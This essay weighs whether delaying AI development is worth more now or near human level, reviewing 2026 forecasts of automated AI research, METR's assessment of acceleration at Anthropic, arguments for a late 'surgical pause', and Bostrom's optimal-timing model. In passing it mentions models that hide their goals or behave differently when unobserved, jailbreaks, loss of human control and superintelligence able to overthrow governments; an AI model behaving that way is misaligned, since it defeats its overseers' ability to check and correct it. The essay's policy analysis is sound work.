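# Delaying AI near human level or earlier: when is extra time worth most?

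## What buying time means, and how far off human-level AI is

In debates about advanced AI, "buying time" means delaying the arrival or use of dangerously capable AI. A law that capped the computing power used to develop new AI models would buy time if it delayed progress by six months. A company would also buy time by keeping a finished model off the market for that long.

People want extra time for several reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI may develop, named five dangers in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*: misuse by small groups, the loss of nearly all jobs, war between great powers, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the loss of human control over AI systems, which Kokotajlo ranked as the worst. The debate over when to delay is mostly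 about that last danger, a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI.

### The terms

A *pause* stops the growth of AI capabilities for a while. For example, every leading developer might agree to train nothing stronger than its current best model until 2028. A *slowdown* lets capabilities keep growing, but more slowly, as they would if limits on computing power stretched one year's progress over three. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the proposal Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours, is mainly a slowdown, with superintelligence around 2040, but it includes a pause.

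*Early time* is delay that comes well before AI can do most expert work, and *late time* is delay that comes when AI can do that work or is just short of it. A one-year halt would be early if it began while people still chose the experiments and checked the results, and late if it began in the month when a company found that its models could run its research without help.

Sources define *human-level AI* differently. The writer Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people, but acknowledges that no single definition is agreed on. Here, those jobs include AI research, so a human-level system could replace the engineer who trains its successor as well as a bookkeeper or a tax lawyer. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every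 task, such as a system that could plan military campaigns better than any general staff and design drugs better than any drug company.

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems reliably act as people intend, and on finding out whether they do. For example, a researcher might test whether a model that behaves well when examined also behaves well when it has reason to think nobody is checking.

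Among the jobs AI might take, AI research gets special attention because automating it could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, very fast progress that feeds on itself once AI does the research that improves AI. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the loop in a conversation with Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A developer starts with a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed stock of data. Better AIs use that stock more efficiently to make progress on AI research, which yields AIs that use the same stock more efficiently still. Erdil said that if this loop runs long enough before it fizzles out, the result might be something like ten years of progress in six months, though he doubts that this will occur soon.

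A *lead* is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. A company with a five-month lead could stop for four months to test its systems and still be in front. People call using the lead this way "burning" it. Some call a short pause, saved for when it would help most, a "surgical pause".

### The question

At which stage of AI development would a one-year delay, or the political effort needed to get one, most reduce the risk of catastrophe?

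The two halves of the question can have different answers, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different halves. If a year of delay were guaranteed at any stage, only its usefulness would matter, meaning what researchers would learn and with what tools. If the political effort is fixed instead, the odds of getting a delay matter too, because the same effort might secure a year at one stage and a month, or nothing, at another. Someone could consistently think that a late year is worth more than an early one and that governments should still push for the early one, because they could actually get it.

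Some people would delay AI only once it is close to human level. Others, including Dickens, would pause as soon as possible. A third group would build the means of pausing now, such as legal powers and ways to check that rivals are keeping an agreement, and use them later. Others want no pause at all, either because they doubt the danger or think the gains from faster progress outweigh it.

### How much early time is left

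All of these positions depend on when AI will start doing AI research, which nobody knows. If that is decades away, there is plenty of early time and little hurry to use it, but if it is next year, "early" and "late" are nearly the same.

Forecasts made in 2026 run from the first months of 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are dating different events. The event closest to the line between early and late time is the automation of AI research, and Kokotajlo's forecasts of it have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) dated a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software work. Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the July interview,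 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028.

That figure was out of date in less than four months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much, so they estimate how much time there is if the world does nothing, which is what anyone deciding when to act needs to know.

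The biggest cause of the revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave METR, which evaluates AI systems, unusually deep access. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

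Twice as fast may sound modest. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explained why it implies a far larger speedup of the researchers themselves:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference. Where the two used to contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since the average of one and three is two. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.
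2. Better software needs researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in which case output grows with the square root of labour. Research that goes two to three times as fast then needs labour to be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is around ten times.

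Cotra calls the final number very uncertain, but it is close to the speedup of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report from the company's internal models. A tenfold speedup of this sort achieves more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work in a day as one. Cotra compares the speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

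Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore follow Cotra's arithmetic, but they have to take its most important input largely on trust.

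Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the set, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. They then used several methods to estimate a new date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the gains that Anthropic staff report in their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 speedup, and a later date when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May. They published in a hurry, called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. Most of these methods start from the same company's recent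 record, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then had second thoughts. Tadepalli's main objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research and learned nothing about what happens after that. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field might require data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect however clever the researcher is. This is a fair objection to the 35–65% figure, but it doesn't affect the 2027 date for automated research, which matters more for how much early time is left. Tadepalli also argues that extra computing power for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. This does bear on the 2027 date, because AI labour would then account for less of the acceleration.

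In the debate that Patel published on 27 November, Kokotajlo said AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it might happen in 2028 or 2029. Patel gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, but that phrase may cover much more than AI research. Most of their disagreement is about the loop that Erdil described. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not to take hold within about three years, while Erdil puts the chance at 10–20%. Erdil's forecast has also moved. The opening part of a 2025 interview with Patel was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for something like human-level AI). Patel noted that the two agreed that the gap in their probabilities was not huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

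Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

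The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute polled AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. Its demanding definition of AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

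A system could do all of its maker's research and still fail this test because it costs too much or can't do one occupation. A 2050 median for AGI as the institute defines it is therefore compatible with a much earlier date for automated AI research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and that the world would be better off if they had left those jobs for last. If he is right about the order, late time will begin while most other professions still look fairly safe from automation.

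The panel also probably underestimated the pace of AI progress. It answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and AI nearly reached one of its short-range forecasts while the survey was still open. The institute had asked how long a software task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only a little. An 18-month comparison can't settle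 what happens by 2050, but it is a reason to put more weight on the earlier part of the panel's range.

Dickens notes in a footnote that by the time a pause has political support and the rules to carry it out, "as soon as possible" may already mean "at human level". How much that matters depends on whose forecast is right. If governments began negotiating in December 2026 and took two years, their pause would start about a year after Lifland and colleagues now expect automated AI research. It would start at Kokotajlo's July median, and more than a decade before Erdil's.

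## The case for saving delay until AI is close to human level

If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will automate AI research in 2027, anyone who wants an early delay has about a year to get one. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe would not seek one, because they think a month of delay will do far more good once AI is close to human level than it would today. Some also worry that a pause now would use up the chance for a better one later.

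In December 2022, researcher Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, listed this idea among the reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI. They argued that safety work might go best just before someone builds the risky system, so it made sense to get close to the danger, stop there and do the work.

In a 2023 comment, Paul Christiano guessed that most of what the safety community was doing was worth a tenth or less of work done closer to catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller. He was responding to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture that criticised arguments, some of them his, that work making AI more capable could be nearly harmless or even helpful. He also gave an example in which faster progress loses the world one year now but gives back half a year later, because companies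 have already made the easy improvements and can't scale up so quickly. If a later year is worth two of today's, the half-year gained makes up for the year lost.

The calculation is about speeding AI up, and at least one reader offered it as the best defence of OpenAI's position at the time, that the safest route was to reach AGI soon and move through the last stages gradually. Christiano himself thought AI progress had probably changed from net beneficial to net harmful around GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. But the same calculation, applied in reverse, is a reason to be wary of pausing early. A one-year pause now would gain nothing if it made the final stretch half a year shorter, for example if companies kept buying chips during the pause and sped up development when it ended.

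Conjecture wanted a much higher standard of proof for arguments in favour of speeding up, since investment, prestige and hype already reward people for finding them. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who uses Christiano's calculation to justify acceleration. It doesn't weaken the claim that later time is worth more, because a person can believe that and still refuse to give up any time now. People defend that claim in four separate ways.

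### AI could do much of the research

An AI that can do AI research can presumably do a good deal of alignment research too. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains why this would increase the scale of the work. A safety group needs time to find and train people, and some turn out better than others. Once an AI can do a job, the group can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. A team of fifty that would need a year to double in size might add a thousand AI workers in a week.

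The copies help only while they are good enough to do the work and still weak enough for people to control. Forethought expects that period to be short if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, because superintelligence would follow quickly. A late delay lengthens the period, whereas an early delay may only postpone it. I find this the strongest argument for late delay.

One challenge to the case for saving delay depends on how AI labour combines with what people already know. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two simple possibilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people have built up 100 units of alignment knowledge and an early pause would let them add 10 more. If AI later contributes a fixed 900 units however much people know, the pause raises the final total by 1%, from 1,000 to 1,010. If AI instead multiplies what people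 know by ten, the pause raises the total by 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100.

Where human judgement is the limiting factor, AI seems better described as multiplying human work. If people still have to direct the AI's research and tell good results from bad ones, those who already know the problem will get more out of it, much as a professor gets more out of graduate students who work in the professor's own field. Part of the late speedup would then depend on earlier human work. The speedup may also be uneven. Mathematics and coding give quick, clear feedback that developers can train on, but philosophy and long-term strategy mostly don't, so during a late pause AI might be least able to help with the questions that are hardest to check.

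### Researchers could study systems like the dangerous ones

Engineers seldom get a complex system right at the first attempt. They improve it by watching how it fails and making changes, so they need a system that fails in the relevant way. For example, researchers can't properly test a method for catching a model that hides its goals until there is a model capable of hiding them.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose describes the years before GPT-3 as a kind of accidental pause, in which alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks little of the results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Most researchers now think the programme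 that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 2016 has little relevance to modern AI. Belrose also thinks Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which introduced many people to the subject, has aged badly. Belrose expects another pause to bring another "winter", in which false but plausible ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them.

Belrose's essay opposes pausing at any stage, arguing in part that a world government strong enough to enforce a pause might become a permanent tyranny. But people who want to save delay for the end can accept its account of the history without accepting the rest of its argument.

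The history is also disputed. In the comments under Belrose's essay, Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction alignment research later took. The blogger Scott Alexander, summing up the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, concluded that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points and a range of practical guesses, a few of which were right but most of which now looked out of date.

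A more practical reply is that researchers still have plenty of work to do on existing models. In 2023, people who study the inner workings of models were still struggling to decipher systems the size of GPT-2, which was four years old. Nobody had found a reliable way to stop "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules. Supporters of an early pause counted this as several years' work that needed no new model. Belrose answered that jailbreaks show a person can manipulate the model, which is also true of the best human beings, and that a model someone can fool may still be trying to do what its user wants. Belrose's essay has no comparable answer on the inner workings of models, where researchers did have a backlog.

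Some people who favor delaying AI earlier add that research needs years as well as good tools, because scientists take a long time to replace a bad theory with a better one. That is true, but scientists usually abandon a bad theory because evidence has built up against it, so extra years help less without a source of that evidence.

The comparison has changed since 2023, when Belrose imagined researchers stuck with GPT-4. A pause that began today would leave them with models that, by METR's estimate, are responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The years before GPT-3 are good evidence that alignment research goes badly with nothing to study, but weak evidence about how much researchers would lose by spending a year on this year's models instead of next year's.

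Some safety work has to be done on a particular model, so it can't start early however good today's models are. Researchers call the extra time, money or lost performance needed to make a particular model safe the "alignment tax". A company can't do this work on a model it hasn't built, as Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *Slowing AI* (2023), a short post on how "crunch time", the last stretch before companies deploy the critical models, differs from the years before it. If the company has six months after finishing the model, it can use them to fix that model's actual faults. Bostrom calls the burst of safety progress that might follow a "safety windfall".

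### Clearer danger would bring in money, people and political will

Besides better research tools, Christiano's estimate also relied on his expectation that spending on safety, and other kinds of adaptation, would rise steeply as the danger became more immediate. He expected spending on capabilities to rise too, but said his estimate already allowed for that. Stein-Perlman likewise expected that, near the end, governments would be trying to act, the safety field would be larger and perhaps more influential, and researchers would have a better idea of what the dangerous models would look like, so they would waste less effort on the wrong ones.

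Political will might shift dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* therefore warns against ruling out an extraordinary national and international effort to restrain AI, though it also discusses the many ways such restraint can fail. Governments have made efforts of that size before. They could also restrict computing power, since the most advanced AI needs huge amounts of it and it comes through a very specific supply chain.

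This argument conflates two kinds of growth, and only the second favours late delay. The first kind takes only time. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies money and people for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. A one-year delay taken early would therefore leave it perhaps 10–25% larger when crunch time began, with the newcomers already trained. Early delay produces this growth at least as well as late delay does. The second kind happens when a frightening event or AI model changes the minds of people who had paid no attention, and a year's delay at today's level of danger would not produce it.

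Stein-Perlman observed that many of the differences between crunch time and earlier periods depend on whether the people in charge realise that the end is near. They might not, because the first sign of human-level AI could be a sharp speed-up in one company's research, and outsiders may see little of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. If a government learns that AI research has been automated some months after the company does, it might spend most of crunch time acting as though it were still early.

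### Delay is scarce, so it should go where it buys most

The last argument is that the opportunity to delay is limited. A company can slow down only so much before it loses its lead, and voters and governments may have only so much patience for a pause. Anyone who believes this will want to save pausing for when it matters most.

Alexander gave the best-known version in October 2023, when he reviewed *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a collection of posts for and against slowing AI that the Effective Altruism Forum had hosted the month before. Thousands of people had by then signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, but Alexander noticed that nobody in the debate defended it. The "surgical pause" would also last six months, but would be timed for just before someone invents dangerous AI. The argument is that a pause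 mainly helps by letting alignment research catch up, and alignment researchers do better with more advanced AI to experiment on.

A longer pause gives more time for research but also more time for rivals to catch up. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The right length is then 1.9999 years, which uses nearly all of the lead for research and still leaves the West ahead. A single leading company could in theory do this alone, without a treaty or new law, though cooperation would allow a longer pause. OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind promised something similar, with varying believability according to Astral Codex Ten.

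Alexander acknowledged that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how big the lead is. If China were really fourteen months behind, a company that stopped for just under two years would give it a ten-month lead. Supporters of the surgical pause therefore want wide safety margins, which means stopping earlier than seems necessary and for less time than the lead seems to allow. Each margin reduces the benefit. Alexander described the idea as more a plea to be strategic about pausing than a worked-out plan.

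Alexander had another reason to use delay sparingly. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought there was a more than 50% chance that the next hundred years without AI would end in extinction or severe decline, most likely through engineered diseases. By those estimates, a very long halt would do more harm than good, while short, well-chosen pauses could make AI much safer with little downside.

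People who think in terms of limited chips have said that a pause in 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, would have achieved almost nothing useful. One reason, given in Astral Codex Ten, is that most people in the debate thought the companies needed more than six months of preparation before training their next big model anyway, so the pause would have stopped very little. Another worry is that people would have seen no concrete results and been less willing to pause again. Those who favour early pauses answer that a first pause could make a second easier, and that researchers had years of work waiting on the models they already had. I think the sceptics are probably right about six months in 2023. Their case is weaker against a pause of two or three years, which would have stopped the next generation of models and given researchers time to work through some of the backlog.

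How scarce delay is depends on how it is achieved. Stein-Perlman doubted that slowing AI now usually competes with slowing it later, but made an exception for leads, since a leading company that uses up its lead now can't use it again later. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) stops only the companies at the front and lets the others catch up. Raising the price of computing power slows everyone about equally. Stopping ideas from leaking out of the leading companies slows the followers most, so it delays AI and also protects the lead. The scarcity argument is strong against one company stopping alone in 2026, but much weaker against a rule that slows everyone.

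### A worked example

A small calculation with numbers invented for illustration combines the four arguments. Let the value of a delay be the probability of getting it, times its length, times the speed of safety research while it lasts, where 1 is the speed of people working without AI.

Suppose an early delay would last twelve months, with research at 1.2 times normal speed. It would yield 12 × 1.2 = 14.4 months' worth of research at normal speed. A late delay would last only four months, but AI would by then have raised research speed to 5 times normal, so it would yield 4 × 5 = 20 months' worth. Neither delay is certain to happen, so the late one has the higher expected yield only if its probability is more than 14.4 ÷ 20, or 72%, of the early one's. If a campaign for an early pause had a 10% chance of success, the late pause would need a chance above 7.2%.

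| What changes | Early delay (research-months) | Late delay (research-months) | How likely late must be, relative to early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.4 | 20 | more than 72% |
| Late research runs at 10 times normal speed | 14.4 | 40 | more than 36% |
| Late research runs at only twice normal speed | 14.4 | 8 | more than 180% |
| Late delay lasts one month | 14.4 | 5 | more than 288% |
| Late delay lasts twelve months | 14.4 | 60 | more than 24% |
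| Early research already runs at twice normal speed | 24 | 20 | more than 120% |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them has the same effect, and the result depends most on the input people disagree about most. Guesses about late research speed might reasonably run from 2 to 10, a fivefold range. Guesses about the odds could span a hundredfold range. Someone who expects a frightening event to push governments to act might think a late pause is ten times as likely as an early one, while someone who expects no company to stop a few months short of a huge commercial prize might think it is a tenth as likely. The odds therefore matter more than the speed in most versions of the calculation. Length matters almost as much as the odds, because a late pause that depends on one company's lead might last only weeks.

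If the two delays are equally likely and have these lengths, the late one is worth more only if research runs at more than 3.6 times normal speed. Someone who thinks research is equally likely to run at 5 times normal speed or stay at 1.2 should use the average, 3.1. The late delay is then worth 12.4 research-months, and it has to be about 16% likelier than the early one to have the higher expected value.

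The formula also treats every month of research as equally useful, so a slim chance of an enormous speedup can dominate the result. *Which questions can't we punt*, a discussion of which strategic questions people should leave for AI to answer later, gives an example that helps correct for this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will eventually do more than a hundred times as much work on some question, making today's work on it nearly worthless, and a 50% chance that it will do no appreciable extra work. Today's work then keeps about half its value, not the hundredth that a simple comparison of quantities would suggest. The extra research may not come in time, because the intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that doesn't do this kind of work, the work might need abilities that AI is slow to acquire, or people might need the answer sooner than they expected.

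The last row of the table may be the most relevant one at the end of 2026. The case for late delay depends on research being more productive later than it is now, and AI is already narrowing that gap. If AI now doubles the speed of safety research, a twelve-month delay now is worth 24 research-months, and a four-month delay at the end would have to be more likely to happen than the early one to have a higher expected value. Someone who argued in 2023 for waiting until AI could help with the research might, by the same reasoning, want the pause to start fairly soon.

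## Bostrom's model of how long to wait, and when

Counting the research-months that a delay provides leaves out the people who die during it. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) built a mathematical model that weighs those deaths against the safety gained by waiting. He summarized the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. He added that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

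The model is *person-affecting*, which here means that it counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom left future generations for later work. He also treated the launch of superintelligence as a single event, although he expects real deployment to be more gradual.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would end ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

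If a launch kills everyone with probability x, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula also allows for how good life is. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

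x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life and did not improve its quality, the threshold would fall to 33%.

The 97% threshold also depends on everyone getting the longer life, which several readers doubted. If one person in ten got it and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77%.

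### Waiting for the risk to fall

In the next version people can wait while safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls (a cut of 10% a year makes r about 0.105), the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

The formula compares the drop in catastrophe risk from each year of waiting with the chance of dying before launch. Bostrom sets that chance at 2.5% a year, to match 40 years of remaining life. If catastrophe risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying first. Once the risk is down to about 19%, another year removes less than 2 points and is no longer worthwhile. The best wait is therefore 9.4 years if the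 risk starts at 50%, 8 months if it starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

In Bostrom's model, long waits are best when safety progress is moderately slow. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If it falls by 99% a year, the best wait is about one year, because the safety work is soon done.

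Bostrom then added three refinements. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the wait is 8.4 years. The accepted risk stays high even with all three refinements. If safety improves by 10% a year, people who start with a 50% risk launch when it has fallen to about 21%.

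### A burst of progress after AGI

So far safety has improved at the same rate throughout. Bostrom's main model drops that assumption, and this is where it bears on early and late time. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and during it the risk falls by a moderate 5% or 10% a year. People then choose how long to hold the finished system back. During this second phase researchers can study the real system and use it as a research assistant, so progress speeds up and later tails off:

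| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before AGI) | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% |

The next table gives the best pause after AGI arrives if progress in phases 1 and 2c is 5% a year. Each column is for a different probability of catastrophe if someone launched AGI today.

| AGI arrives in | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
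|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best pause is shorter when AGI is further off, because more safety work has happened by then. At a starting risk of 1%, the best choice is always to launch immediately.

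Those figures take the arrival date of AGI as fixed. Bostrom also let the decision-maker bring it forward. In 34 of the 42 cases where that was possible, the best launch date came before AGI would otherwise have existed. Suppose AGI is ten years away and the extinction risk from launching today is 50%. The best course in the model is to get AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. By Bostrom's assumed rates, the risk at launch would be 26%. Waiting the ten years and then pausing for the same 1.3 years would lower it to 16%. In the model, getting superintelligence ten years sooner is worth the extra ten percentage points of extinction risk.

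In the model, people can speed up progress towards AGI but can't slow it down, so they can't choose the early delay that many supporters of a pause want. Adding that option wouldn't change the result where hurrying is best, but the comparison with early delay is less direct than the slogan suggests.

Bostrom assumed the burst of progress. He gives sensible reasons to expect one, but no measurement supports his figures of 70% and 0.3 years, and all eight of his scenarios use the same figures for phases 2a and 2b. Together these phases cut the risk by almost half in 1.3 years. His results depend closely on these assumptions. Of the 56 best pauses he reports, 32 are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the times at which he set progress to slow down.

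Suppose there is no burst, AGI is ten years off, and the risk falls by 5% a year both before and after it arrives. By Bostrom's formulas, people should then not pause at all if the risk starts at 50%, and should pause for about seven years if it starts at 80%. With the burst, the best pause is 1.3 years in both cases. The main reason to hurry to AGI also disappears, because reaching it would no longer speed up safety research. So anyone who doubts that near-human AI will greatly speed up alignment research has little reason to accept the short late pause based on this model.

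### Testing before launch

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. They update their risk estimate after each result and launch once it is low enough.

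Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help set the length of the wait. With AGI available now and slow later progress, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system started at 1% risk and 8.9 years if it started at 99%. Compared with a fixed pause and no tests, the gain is at most 3.6% of the model's measure of value. In one scenario, testing brings the average launch two years sooner, at slightly higher risk, because systems that keep passing no longer have to wait.

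The more useful lesson is to commit in advance to a rule based on evidence rather than to a date. Bostrom notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Whose lives count

Most critics objected to counting only people now alive. In comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that even those people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that love of family can favor speed as well as delay, since children also want their parents to live long enough for a cure. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needed separate treatment, and defended the narrow view as one part of a fuller ethics.

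Another commenter thought the view too weak even for that, because earlier generations who followed it would have risked humanity's survival for any faint hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. That is true, but as the commenter said, caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction.

A small amount of concern for the future changes the answer a great deal. One reader re-ran the simple waiting model and asked how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell only from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every launch date in that version moved back by at least four years. (The same reader found a misprint: for a 95% risk that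 falls by 1% a year, the best wait should be about 31 years, not 14.)

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the risks of delay for people now alive and for future generations. People now alive face a yearly risk of death of about 0.75%, and humanity faces perhaps a 0.1% yearly risk from existential threats other than AI. On those figures, a five-year delay would give each living person roughly a 4% chance of missing whatever superintelligence brings, and more than 300 million people would die in the meantime. The delay would also expose humanity to about half a percentage point of existential risk from threats other than AI. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should accept the delay if it lowers the risk from AI by more than half a point, while someone who cares only about people now alive should want a reduction of about four points. A pause that substantially improved safety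 could meet both thresholds.

If the 0.1% were the only downside of waiting, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would justify waiting about 29 years. The 0.1% is a guess, and a world full of advanced but not superintelligent AI might be more dangerous than that. But a delay of a few years would still be justified unless the true figure were many times higher.

A different worry concerns footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper, which allows readers to treat the probability of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then as good as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, since it would probably leave no survivors.

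Bostrom replied that the simplest model only compares life expectancies and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later versions take more into account. He also argued that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the second deal leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. The commenter answered that the same comparison works against the later versions with a smaller percentage. That seems right. The distinction between killing and allowing also helps Bostrom less than he suggests, because his model is about when to launch, and launching is an action.

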